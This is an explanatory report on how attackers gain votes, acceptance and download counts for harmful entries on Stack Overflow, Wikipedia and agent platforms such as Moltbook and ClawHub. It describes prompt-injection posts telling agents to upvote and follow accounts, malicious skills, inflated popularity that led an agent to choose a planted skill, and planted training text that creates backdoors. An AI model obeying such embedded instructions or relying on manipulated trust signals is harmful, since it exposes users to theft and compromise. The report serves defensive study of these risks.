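# Manipulation of trusted answers on knowledge platforms used by AI agents

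## How an answer becomes trusted, and how that trust can be misused

Question-and-answer sites and wikis let almost anyone publish technical advice, and they rely on readers to sort the good from the bad. Readers do this by ticking the answer that worked, voting, or reporting that a fix held up. These trust signals save later readers from checking everything again. Manipulation of trusted answers is the attempt to obtain such signals for a harmful entry, so that people or AI systems will rely on it. It is a computer security problem, though much of it depends on how online communities give credit. It can now also affect AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing and running code, because they have begun to read the same pages as programmers.

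### How Stack Overflow turns contributions into trust

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programming. A programmer posts a specific problem, other users post answers, and the asker may mark one as accepted by clicking a tick beside it. The asker can later move or remove the tick. According to *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, a help page for Stack Overflow's private edition for companies, acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker personally. Some askers never come back to accept an answer, and some leave the tick where it is after a better answer has arrived. Nobody has to check an answer for security before it is accepted, so an asker who wanted an error message to go away can sincerely accept code that removes the message by switching off a safety check.

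Other users vote an answer up or down, and the site displays the balance as a score. Since 2021, Stack Overflow has listed the highest-scoring answer first by default. Before that, the accepted answer came first regardless of its score, as it still does on some sister sites. An adversary therefore needs votes to reach the top of a Stack Overflow page, but only the asker's acceptance on a site that pins the accepted answer.

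Both kinds of approval also add to the author's reputation, a number that Stack Overflow describes as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". An acceptance earns the answer's author 15 points and the asker 2, and an upvote earns the author 10. Points unlock privileges such as voting, which traditionally takes 15 points for an upvote and 125 for a downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025), so a single acceptance lets a new account upvote. Editing other people's posts takes 2,000 points, according to *Stack Overflow Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page in a software directory. Roughly eighty answers with one acceptance and one upvote each would earn that many. Users with fewer points can only suggest edits, which other users review. The editing privilege covers the whole site, so somebody who earned every point with answers about spreadsheets may edit an answer about encryption.

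Reputation can also pass from one user to another. A user who wants more attention for a question can offer a bounty of 50 to 500 of their own reputation points, which go to the author of the winning answer, according to *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021). The paper reproduces a complaint from a user who answered a question with a 50-point bounty and heard nothing for five days. Hours before the deadline, a newcomer posted a near copy of the answer, and the asker accepted it within minutes. This is one side's account and doesn't prove collusion, but it shows how much depends on the asker, who alone decides which answer to accept. The paper also describes voting rings, groups of accounts that repeatedly vote for one another's posts.

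Stack Overflow has recently made it easier to take part. In 2025 it extended "free votes" to all users, which let newcomers vote before they have earned the usual points. If those votes count towards a post's score as ordinary votes do, a new account can influence the ranking without first earning reputation. In February 2026 the company also opened the site to questions that ask for opinions and experience (Stack Overflow, 2026), and the redesign it previewed that month makes room for peer recommendations beside the single right answer (Stack Overflow, 2026). Recommendations are harder to test than bug fixes. A reader can run a fix and see whether the error disappears, but may need months to disprove a claim that one library is "more dependable" than another.

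Wikipedia articles have no tick or score. Readers normally see the current text, and even a sentence added a minute ago inherits the trust the page has built up over the years. Articles are protected mostly by other volunteer editors, who notice bad changes and undo them. Spolsky was optimistic about this arrangement in Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow is a Wiki* (2008). He recalled that journalists had written about mistakes in Wikipedia articles, only for editors to correct the articles before the columns reached print. He expected Stack Overflow to improve in the same way, because voting there never closes and users can edit anything. His argument is fair for visible mistakes but much weaker for deliberately hidden ones, because editors have to notice a problem before they can fix it.

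### Who relies on the answers

Most people who use an old answer had no part in judging it. Spolsky reported in 2008 that 81% of Stack Overflow's traffic came from search engines, brought by people looking for an existing answer to their problem. Such readers take the tick and the score as a summary of other people's experience and copy the code. Some will read it line by line first, while others will only check that it works.

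AI agents reach the same text through retrieval, in which software fetches outside text and adds it to the model's context. When an agent encounters an error, it turns the error into a search query, and its software places the matching passages next to the user's request. The model then uses all of this text to write code or a command to run. Stack Overflow (2025) offers a server for this purpose, built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside data. The company capped use of the beta version at 100 requests a day. The software between the platform and the agent determines whether the agent receives an answer's score and tick along with its text. Even if it does, the model receives the score as more text and has to work out how much weight to give it.

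Language models also learn from such pages in bulk during training. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow has licensed its archive to Google and OpenAI. If a page is corrected after a model is trained on it, the correction does not reach the model until its developer trains it again on newer text.

The balance between these readers is shifting. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. The survey was voluntary and covered all AI tools, so the figure does not measure how often agents fetch Stack Overflow pages. Tech Times reports that new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to under 10,000 by late 2025. With fewer visitors, fewer people may notice a bad answer, although the number of questions does not show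 how many people still vote.

Some companies now build agent answer platforms, which are shared stores of technical knowledge that AI agents search, write to and confirm, with or without human approval. A confirmation is a report by an agent or a person that an entry worked for them. Stack Overflow has released an agent answer platform, Stack Overflow for Agents, as a beta. FeedBagel's *Stack Overflow Launches Platform for AI Coding Agents* describes Mozilla.ai's cq as a proposed platform of the same type.

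### What an adversary can hide in a useful answer

A planted entry is an answer, edit or comment that an adversary publishes so that others will rely on it. Useful planted entries are more worrying than crude spam, because spam seldom earns trust. A content backdoor is a harmful effect hidden in an entry that otherwise works as described, and it can take four forms.

The most familiar misuse of a trusted answer is to include code with a hidden weakness. A snippet might connect to a server as the asker wanted but skip the check that the server is genuine. The reader tests the connection, finds that it works, and copies the code into their program along with the weakness.

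Alternatively, the visible code may be harmless, but the danger may be in a malicious package or behind a link. A package is reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Even a careful reviewer of the answer will miss a malicious package unless they also inspect the package itself.

An answer can cause harm without containing any code. For example, it can solve the asker's problem but include a false claim that a certain security warning is safe to ignore, so readers who follow the advice do the damage themselves.

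The remaining form is prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text in a page or other content and treats it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved page in one stream of text. Developers can label the page as reference material and train models to respect the label, but the model still has to rely on interpretation to tell the page from the request. A person would probably ignore a sentence in a programming answer that orders an assistant to do something unrelated, but an agent with permission to run commands might follow it. If the agent saves the text for later use, it can also affect later tasks. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists "Memory and Context Poisoning" among its ten main risks for agent applications.

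Honest error can look exactly like any of the first three forms. A careless programmer and an adversary may publish the same insecure lines, and a reader who copies them faces the same risk either way. The text alone rarely reveals intent, so a count of insecure answers measures exposure but not the number of attacks. Intent still matters for defence, because someone who has made a mistake will usually accept a correction, whereas an adversary can choose the page with the most readers, arrange votes and adapt to whatever reviewers look for.

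A training backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from planted training text and shows only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears. Unlike a content backdoor, which is in the entry, it is in the model. Deleting a planted answer therefore protects later visitors to the page but does not change a model already trained on it. Planted text can also affect a model without creating a trigger, by teaching it an insecure practice that it repeats to every user.

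### From posting to harm in four steps

An attack of this sort has four steps: entry, promotion, persistence and adoption. Suppose, as a harmless example, that someone asks how to sort a folder of holiday photos by date and label each one with the camera that took it. A prankster posts a short script that does both. To find the camera names, the script downloads a list from a small website the prankster owns.

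Entry means getting the text into a place where others may come to trust it. The prankster needs only an account to post an answer, but changing someone else's well-regarded answer would take either 2,000 points or a reviewer's consent. Platforms' design documents set out who may write what. Case reports of real attacks are the best evidence that entry happens, but they cover only attacks that somebody discovered, so they don't show how often attempts succeed.

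During promotion, the entry gathers trust signals. The prankster could use a second account to ask the question and accept the answer, or recruit friends to vote. Neither may be necessary, because the script works and strangers who try it will vote it up in good faith, based on what they saw. Relevant research includes field studies of coordinated votes, experiments on how people vote, and theoretical work on the resources an adversary needs to pass off many accounts as independent people.

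Persistence is how long the entry stays available and trusted. Users don't complain about the script because their photographs are in order. Some copy it into their own projects, where they won't see a later warning on the original page. Researchers can measure how long unsafe answers remain in place, but most of the answers they find are probably honest mistakes. A planted entry might last longer because its author has tried to hide the fault, or disappear sooner if moderators find the accounts behind it.

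Adoption occurs when a reader's answer or action depends on the planted entry, and the adoption rate is the share of cases in which this happens. A person might paste the script, an agent might retrieve and run it, or a model trained on it might offer it to a user. The prankster then replaces every name on the list with "duck", and the next time the script runs, it credits a whole summer's photographs to "duck". Experiments with people, agents and trained models provide evidence about adoption by each kind of reader.

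The steps multiply. With some simplification, the expected number of affected readers is

*N* = *p* × *d* × *r* × *a*

where *p* is the chance that the entry gets in and gains trust, *d* the number of days it lasts, *r* the number of readers a day and *a* the adoption rate. Take invented values of 0.5, 300 days, 40 readers and 2%, and the result is 120. If reviewers found the entry after 30 days, the result would fall to 12 without any reader becoming more careful. The formula also shows why evidence about one step cannot settle the whole matter. An experimenter who places a harmful page directly in front of an agent has set *p* to one. The result may be an excellent estimate of *a* and still leave open how often an agent would meet such a page in ordinary use.

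### Changes made after approval

The people who voted for the prankster's answer judged a script that worked. Later readers ran the same script and got a different result, even though nobody had edited the answer. Security engineers use the term "time of check to time of use" for this kind of gap, in which something changes after one person checks it and before another uses it.

On Stack Overflow, votes belong to a post rather than to one version of it, so an edited answer keeps its score and its accepted-answer tick. An edit allows earlier voters to change their votes, but they have to come back and reread the answer. An investigator can check the public edit history, but someone in a hurry who sees a score of 200 cannot tell how many of those votes came before the latest edit.

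An answer can also become dangerous while its text stays the same. A website's owner may let the domain name lapse, and a stranger may register it and put something else at the old address. A package's maintainer may hand it over to a new owner, who can publish a new version under the trusted name. If an answer names the package without a version number, readers who follow it will usually install the newest release. Neither change appears in the page's edit history. Recording which version of the answer each voter saw would expose a suspicious edit, but catching a lapsed domain or a transferred package requires someone to check what the answer points to, and to keep checking after voting has slowed.

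## Recorded attempts to plant harmful content in trusted places

Security companies write most of the case reports on these attacks, though occasionally an outsider notices something odd and investigates. A full report would include who planted what, which trust signal they relied on, how long the entry lasted, how someone found it and what harm it did, but few reports include all of these details.

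### Malicious packages in programming answers

Python programmers install most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. In late May 2024, a new user named PhilipsPY published a package there called pytoileur and described it as a "Cool package". Its installation file looked nearly empty when opened. Sonatype, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, reported in *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* (2024) that the file downloaded Windows spyware targeting browser data and cryptocurrency accounts.

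On Stack Overflow, an account about two days old replied to at least three programmers who wanted debugging help and told them to install pytoileur, which had nothing to do with their problems. Neither Sonatype nor the press reports mention any upvotes or acceptances for these answers. The askers had little reason to accept a package that fixed nothing. The adversary seems to have relied on the site's reputation and on readers too new to programming to see that the advice made no sense.

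The attack lasted only days. Sonatype's scanner flagged the package soon after publication, and PyPI's maintainers took it down on 28 May. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the package's author then uploaded the same package under a new version number. Stack Overflow told the outlet that it had removed the content and taken steps to suspend the account.

Sonatype counted 264 downloads, and The Hacker News later reported 316 from the same counter. Neither figure measures how many people the Stack Overflow answers reached. IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* (2024) describes the 264 downloads as following the account's advertising, but Sonatype counted from the package's publication and didn't separate readers of the answers from other downloaders.

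Download counts also don't measure how many people were harmed. PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) describes another malicious package, which was downloaded 116 times in about 40 hours. Many of those downloads came from mirrors, servers that automatically copy the registry, and others probably came from researchers and PyPI staff inspecting the package. The administrator who investigated it found no definitive way to count the people who had run the malware. The same problem applies to pytoileur, and none of the reports on it identifies a victim.

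A more careful campaign began a month later on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. *StackExchange Abused to Spread Malicious Python Package That Drains Victims' Crypto Wallets*, by Gelb and Zornstein of Checkmarx, another software security company, describes the campaign. It targeted people who traded on Raydium, a cryptocurrency exchange built on the Solana blockchain. Raydium had no official Python package, so the attacker published one under its name. The attacker then posted a detailed answer recommending the package in a popular thread about Raydium, which had thousands of views.

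Anyone who installed "raydium" also received a second package, spl-types, which it listed as a requirement. The malicious code was in spl-types. Its first version, uploaded on 25 June, was harmless, and the attacker published the malicious versions on 3 July.

This time the attack did real damage. The malware sent screenshots from infected computers to the attacker's account on Telegram, a messaging service, and the researchers saw some of them. They recognised one victim from personal details on the screen and got in touch, but the victim's Solana wallet had already been emptied. Another screenshot showed a Windows security scan that found no threats while the theft was under way. Gelb and Zornstain don't say whether either person found the package through the planted answer, or whether the answer received votes or was accepted. It may not have needed votes or acceptance, because it looked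 competent and the thread already had an audience.

The Hacker News (2024) reports 2,082 downloads across the campaign's five packages. iCrewPlay (2024), an Italian technology site, lists 762 for raydium and 776 for spl-types. Installing raydium normally downloads spl-types too, so the total probably counts many installations twice. SC Media's *Infostealing PyPI packages spread through StackExchange* relays a claim that the malware had compromised more than 2,000 blockchain projects, but that figure seems to be the download count misreported as a count of victims.

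Deleting the answer left at least one other recommendation of the attacker's software online. The Hacker News found a guide on Medium, a blogging site outside the control of Stack Exchange's moderators, that explained how to trade on Raydium with raydium-sdk, another of the five packages. Its author had published it on 29 June, and readers were still asking for help with the installation on 27 July. Checkmarx told the outlet that the guide was not the attacker's work. If so, its author was recommending the package in good faith.

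### Trust earned over years

The two package campaigns relied on new or unknown accounts. The adversary behind the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include, was more patient. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send small, useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who had maintained the project for years without pay. In 2022 several accounts with almost no history complained on the project's mailing list about its slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Many investigators suspect that the same adversary ran these accounts, but nobody has proved it. By spring 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the software.

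Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. Part of the harmful code was in the release files but not in the public source code that other programmers would normally read. Collin's confidence in Jia Tan gave Jia Tan the right to publish releases and everybody else a reason not to compare them with the source.

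Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because SSH logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, roughly five weeks after the first affected release. By then the affected releases had reached test and development editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run, and nobody has documented a victim.

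The XZ Utils attacker worked for more than two years, and the backdoor lasted five weeks before it was discovered. Review deserves little credit for that. The people responsible for deciding whom to trust had trusted the attacker, and had the backdoor run slightly faster, it might have gone unnoticed until it was on a large share of the world's servers. XZ Utils has no votes or accepted answers, so the case isn't direct evidence about those, but it does show that someone was willing to do years of honest work to gain a position of trust. The nearest equivalent on Stack Overflow is a user who has earned the right to edit other people's answers without review.

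False claims can last for years. From about 2012 to 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles on Chinese Wikipedia about medieval Russian history that she had invented, including wars and a great silver mine at Kashin. She claimed to have a degree in Russian history and family connections with Russia, and she ran several other accounts that supported her. Fellow editors gave her an award for her contributions.

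A novelist who writes under the name Yifan came across the silver mine while looking for material for a book. He found nothing about it on Russian Wikipedia and asked Russian speakers to check the references. Some cited pages or editions did not exist. He published his doubts in June 2022, and Zhemao apologised. She said she could not read the scholarly sources properly, had relied on translation software and had invented material to fill the gaps.

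Zhemao deceived readers but apparently meant them no harm. The damage was to the encyclopedia, and editors had translated some of the material for Wikipedias in other languages. The articles survived because they were long and obscure, supported one another, and cited books that few Chinese readers could check. This is worrying for programming sites because no scanner can flag an imaginary silver mine or a false statement that a security warning is safe to ignore. A planted answer of the latter type could plausibly outlast a malicious package by years.

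### Posts addressed to AI agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. It resembles the discussion site Reddit more than an answer platform, but its readers are the same kind of software that now reads programming answers. For *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026), who work at the Norwegian research organisation Simula, collected 19,802 posts from Moltbook's first 72 hours and found that 506 (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at AI agents reading them.

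Many of the instructions were attempts to collect trust signals. The busiest account published 60 such posts, nearly all identical, with instructions for any agent reading them to upvote the post and follow a particular account. Someone who wants votes from people must persuade them, pay them or create fake accounts. If agents obey text on the page, a post can collect votes just by being read, and every vote makes it more visible to other agents.

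Riegler and Gautam didn't measure whether any agent obeyed the text. They explain what could happen if an agent processed it without safeguards, but the abstract of *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) goes further and calls the techniques "both effective and scalable". The counts don't support either claim, because they record what was posted, not what readers did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites the same figure as a sign that the risk of prompt injection isn't hypothetical, which is fair if it means that people are attempting it.

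The sample covers about 45% of the posts that Moltbook reported at the time and barely 1% of the comments, so 506 isn't the total for the platform. The researchers give no error rate for their method of recognising injections. There were also fewer than 506 attackers, since one account published 60 of the posts.

Votes on Moltbook were already hard to interpret. A manifesto that called for the destruction of humanity had more than 65,000 upvotes, and another post had 315,446. Riegler and Gautam could not tell whether agents had cast that many votes or someone had manipulated the scores. The content also should not be taken as evidence of what agents want. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler said of the most prolific manipulators, "They were instructed to have this behaviour."

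A separate test by the security company Zenity comes closer to measuring adoption. The Decoder reports that Zenity's researchers published Moltbook posts linking to a site they controlled, which received more than 1,000 distinct agent connections from over 70 countries within a week. The researchers deliberately asked for nothing beyond the visit, and an agent that follows a link might still refuse to install a program or hand over a password. In Zenity's laboratory tests, posts written as stories worked and crude injections did not. If that holds for agents in general, most of the copied commands among the 506 were probably harmless, and the posts to worry about are ones that a search for obvious commands would miss.

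### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free AI assistant previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It runs on its user's own computer, where it can read files, send messages and execute commands. Users extend it with skills from a public registry called ClawHub. A skill contains instructions, and sometimes code, for a task such as managing a calendar. Skills are more like software packages than answers, but users still have to choose among entries published by strangers, as they do with answers.

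Fortune (2026) reported that the monitoring project OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills uploaded within days, most of them posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. One had reached ClawHub's front page. The project updated its own account twice in early February because the number kept growing (OpenSourceMalware, 2026).

Koi (2026), a security company, then audited the whole registry and judged 341 of 2,857 skills (12%) malicious. This is unusually good evidence for a case report because Koi examined every skill, so it can give a share as well as a count. But 335 of the 341 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which had published near-copies of the same few skills under slightly different names. The 12% therefore reflects how easily one adversary could publish more than how many adversaries there were. Koi doesn't say how many people installed the skills.

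Most of these skills asked users to first install an extra program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Professional-looking documentation was the main trust signal, and some skills had names that resembled ClawHub's own. Two of the remaining six were content backdoors in the strict sense. They contained what looked like a working search tool for a betting market, with a harmful command hidden in the search code. A user who tested the skill by running a search would have triggered the attack.

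By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that another firm, Bitdefender, found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. The firms looked at different sets of skills at different times, so these percentages are not evidence of a trend.

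ClawHub responded by adding automatic scanning. Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that users could download. Another company had publicly described one of them in March, but it was still available in mid-May with a clean result from one of the scanners. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Scanning had made matters slightly worse for those skills in one respect, because a user who saw "Pass" on a malicious listing had a new reason to trust it.

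One of the five skills gave financial advice. Whenever a user asked it a question, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommended products through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without editing the skill.

### False popularity on ClawHub

Two groups of researchers have tested whether fake popularity can bring real users to a planted skill. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill containing a harmless imitation of a backdoor. He told The Stack that he had raised its download count above 4,000 by sending the same request repeatedly, which worked because ClawHub neither limited requests nor checked whether they came from one person. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended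 the experiment.

A version of the skill is also available from ClawKit, a third-party directory. ClawKit's page for it, *What Would Elon Do?*, has the label "Official Verified" above a description of the skill as a "Security Research Demo" and a warning not to trust popularity figures.

The other demonstration is Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* (2026). By March, ClawHub had rules against counting repeated downloads, but Silverfort's researchers found a part of the software that did not apply them. They published a skill for managing email and calendars, then faked more than 20,000 downloads of it. Within minutes it ranked first in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, each time sending the user's account name and network domain to the researchers. They reported the flaw on 16 March, and ClawHub fixed it within 24 hours.

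Runs are better evidence of exposure than downloads because somebody's computer must have executed the code, but the number of runs isn't the number of people. A single agent that used the skill once an hour would account for 144 runs in six days, so 27 such agents could produce the whole total. The spread over more than 50 cities suggests at least several dozen installations. Silverfort also published no comparison skill with an uninflated download count, so the figures can't show how many users installed the email skill because of the fake downloads and how many might have installed it anyway.

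Silverfort then asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the planted one and explained that it had the highest score. ClawHub's search software calculated that score partly from the download count, so the inflated count made the skill look better to the agent. This was one agent answering one request, and other models might choose differently. But even a careful model could be misled if it sees only a name, a summary and a score, because it has little other information to judge by.

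Researchers faked these download counts and announced what they had done, but criminals use the same method elsewhere. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* (2026) describes a program that tampers with copied cryptocurrency addresses. Its distributor promoted it through fake accounts on software-sharing sites and through a YouTube channel with suspicious jumps in views and glowing comments that were probably coordinated. The distributor also got articles about its tools onto legitimate news websites.

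### Which attacks become cases

Case reports cover only discovered attacks, and two of these were discovered largely by luck. Freund noticed a half-second delay and Yifan was looking for a silver mine to use in a novel; neither was looking for an attacker. Other planted entries have probably gone unnoticed, and the most successful may still be in place under the name of a helpful and well-regarded contributor.

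The record also reflects what investigators know how to find. Sonatype and Koi look for malicious software with tools that recognise suspicious commands and known servers, and an answer that recommends a weak security setting contains neither. If an adversary planted such an answer, somebody would most likely correct it as an ordinary mistake, and nobody would write a case report. Commercial interest probably adds to the imbalance. Sonatype, Checkmarx, Koi, Silverfort and Palo Alto Networks all promote their own products alongside their findings, which gives them a reason to publish the largest number available. This doesn't make the findings false, and other firms confirmed several of them.

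Attribution is weak in almost all of these cases. Ax Sharma of Sonatype told The Hacker News that linking pseudonymous accounts is difficult without access to a platform's logs. He connected the two pytoileur accounts because both were new and did nothing except publish or promote the package. That inference is sensible, but the same method would fail against an adversary who used older accounts or answered a few honest questions first. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Apart from the researchers who planted entries as a demonstration, only Zhemao has admitted responsibility.

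The largest gap in the case reports is whether having their answers accepted would have brought the attackers more victims. Both campaigns on programming sites involved planted answers, but there is no report that an asker accepted one or that anyone voted for it. The victim who lost a Solana wallet may never have seen the answer. The cases do establish that adversaries post harmful recommendations where programmers look for help.

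## How often trusted entries are unsafe, and how long they stay

The case reports don't show whether votes and acceptance would have helped the attackers. Studies of ordinary answers, most of them written by well-meaning people, partly answer this question. If accepted and highly voted answers are usually safer than the rest, a planted answer with a security flaw has to get past a community that tends to notice such flaws. Otherwise, it can gain approval like any other answer that works.

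### Stack Overflow code in Android apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched Android apps for insecure code that also appeared on Stack Overflow. They first collected the 3,834 distinct Android snippets on the site that used a security library, such as one for encryption. Two reviewers labelled 1,360 by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and the researchers used the labels to train a program to classify the whole set. The program was right about 90% of the time in its best test, and it classed 1,161 snippets (30%) as insecure.

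The researchers then looked for matching code in 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play. They found security-related snippets in 200,672 apps (15.4%), and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

These figures mostly reflect one snippet from a Stack Overflow question rather than an answer. The snippet switches off the check that a server is genuine, and it appeared in 180,388 apps, about 92% of all those with insecure code. People who ask for help usually post code they already have, so the snippet was probably circulating elsewhere too. The researchers acknowledge that a match doesn't prove a developer copied the code from Stack Overflow. Only 40,786 apps (3.1%) contained a snippet from an answer. That is still a large number for someone trying to spread a planted answer, and the sample left out paid apps and all software for other systems.

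### Whether accepted answers are safer

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of acceptance in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* They studied security code written in Java, and kept only code that appeared on Stack Overflow more than once in similar form so that the sample was small enough to check by hand. They labelled an answer insecure if it broke any of a fixed set of rules, for example by using an encryption key that was too short.

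Of the 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) were insecure. Among answers about encrypted connections, 70% were insecure. Neither percentage applies to Stack Overflow as a whole, because most answers have nothing to do with security and the sample contained only duplicated code.

Askers had accepted 297 of the 785 secure answers (38%) and 239 of the 644 insecure ones (37%). The ratio between these two rates measures how much the tick tells a reader about security:

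(239 / 644) ÷ (297 / 785) ≈ 0.98

If the ratio were exactly 1, accepted answers would be as likely to be insecure as other answers. At 0.98, learning that an answer in this sample was accepted lowers the estimated chance that it is insecure from 45.1% to 44.6%.

Votes were no better a guide to which answers were secure. A test comparing the ranking of answers found no significant difference between the scores of secure and insecure ones (*p* = 0.97). The insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5, probably because a few very popular ones pulled it up. In the Android study, secure answers averaged 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4, so sorting by score would have given a reader little protection in either sample.

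Authors of secure answers had more reputation points on average than authors of insecure ones, but the difference was small (Cliff's delta = 0.07). In a randomly chosen pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the secure answer's author would have the higher reputation only 7 percentage points more often than the lower.

Chen and colleagues also looked at "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, and found that 71 of these users' 208 answers (34%) were insecure. (The paper's introduction gives different counts, 26 of 72, but a similar percentage.) They conclude that reputation fails as a guide to security. That seems a little harsh, since trusted users' answers were insecure less often than the rest of the sample (47%), though a third is still a large share.

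These samples are old, and their age matters. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier studies with data from 2022 or 2023, and four gave significantly different results. The share of accepted Python answers with insecure code had fallen from 9.8% to 2.2%. In C and C++, the number of snippets with a detected weakness rose from 11,748 to 30,254, while the number of snippets long enough to study grew by only 30%. The replication used a newer version of the scanner, which may explain part of the rise in detected weaknesses.

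The finding about reputation held up better. In Python, authors with high and low reputation were about equally likely to post insecure code, as in the original study. In C and C++, reputation had an extremely small effect on the number of weaknesses.

The replication also compared accepted answers with others, and its detection tool flagged 7.72% of the accepted ones and 6.61% of the rest as insecure. When Jallow and Bugiel checked the tool's output by hand, only 11% of the flagged posts were insecure, so these percentages mostly count false alarms. The evidence that acceptance is not a sign of security therefore still comes largely from the 2019 sample of Java answers.

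### Why voters miss weaknesses

Suppose an app refuses to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. The programmer finds a Stack Overflow answer with a few lines of code that make the app accept any certificate. The error disappears, and the programmer upvotes the answer. Anyone who can intercept the app's traffic can now impersonate the server, but nothing in normal use reveals this. An attack would harm the app's users, who have probably never seen the answer and can't change the programmer's vote.

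An insecure answer can also look almost identical to a secure one. Chen and colleagues examined ten groups of near-duplicate snippets that included both kinds, and in every group the secure and insecure snippets called the same functions with different settings. In one group, a user with 27,700 points had posted both versions, which used AES, a standard encryption method, in different modes. The insecure mode, ECB, turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the original remain visible. Both versions encrypt a message and recover it correctly. An adversary could therefore copy a good answer and change one setting, and the code would still pass every test voters are likely to try.

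Some insecure answers followed accepted practice when they were posted, and they keep the votes they received then even after the advice goes out of date. But in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already obsolete when posted. Obsolete advice isn't always insecure, but this finding suggests that voters often approve old methods that still work.

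None of these measurements can distinguish mistakes from attacks. One user in the Java study had posted nine insecure snippets and had more points than 98% of the site's users. The researchers read the user's profile, found no sign of deliberate deception and concluded that the user didn't know about the flaws. They are probably right, but an adversary who posted the same snippets and kept a respectable profile would have looked the same.

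### How rarely insecure answers change

Jallow and Bugiel checked whether anyone had fixed the snippets labelled insecure in the 2017 Android study. Of the 687 they could trace, edits had made nine (1.3%) secure over seven years. They also followed 16,343 snippets from a later study, and only eight moved between the secure and insecure categories in five years. These snippets concern encryption in Java, where few readers can spot a mistake and even fewer are confident enough to correct someone else's code.

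Answers on other topics are updated somewhat more often, but still not often. In the C and C++ data, 80.6% of snippets with a detected weakness were never revised. Zhang and colleagues found that only 20.5% of obsolete answers were updated after somebody noticed the problem. In the earlier formula for the number of readers affected, *d* (the number of days an entry lasts) can easily reach the thousands for an honest mistake. Nobody has a comparable figure for planted answers.

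Even these figures cover only known types of flaw. The Java researchers used rules about weak ciphers, short keys and missing checks, and the C and C++ researchers used a scanner with a fixed list of weaknesses. Either method would count a snippet as safe if its only flaw was of an undiscovered type.

Readers who notice a flaw often comment on the answer instead of editing it. Jallow and Bugiel used software to classify 49 million Stack Overflow comments and found that 8.1% were relevant to security. These comments were on about 3.1 million posts, and only 3% of those posts had also received an edit whose description mentioned security. These figures exaggerate how often flaws are left unfixed, because most code edits have no description and a comment can discuss security without reporting a flaw. Still, much of the site's security knowledge is in the comments below the code it concerns.

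A warning in a comment doesn't seem to stop people copying insecure code. In the Android study, insecure snippets with warnings appeared in apps more often than those without, and the snippet found in 180,388 apps had warnings beneath it. Insecure answers with a warning also averaged a score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without. This is probably because popular pages have more readers, so they are more likely to attract both people who copy the code and someone who knows what is wrong with it.

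Many insecure answers have no warning. Chen and colleagues looked at 32 near-identical answers that made a program trust every server. One had a warning in its text, six had a warning in the comments, and the other 25 had no warning. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32.

Where warnings exist, they tend to be brief. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), which compares Stack Overflow's warnings with those of three language models, attributes this partly to people posting warnings as comments. An AI agent may never see those comments if its software retrieves only the answer.

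*SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model related Stack Overflow discussions and asks it to repair insecure code. In one example, a comment warned that a Python setting could let an outsider run commands on the computer. The model removed the setting and restricted the program to a list of approved commands. In another example, the model fixed a flaw that no comment mentioned directly, so its existing knowledge must have contributed, as it may have in the first example. A platform that serves answers to agents could at least include the comments.

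### How long hoaxes survived on Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers better evidence about deliberate deception because its editors label and delete hoaxes. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 articles about invented people, places or events that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes, discussed and deleted. The study leaves out false sentences in genuine articles, which are more like planted edits but much harder to collect.

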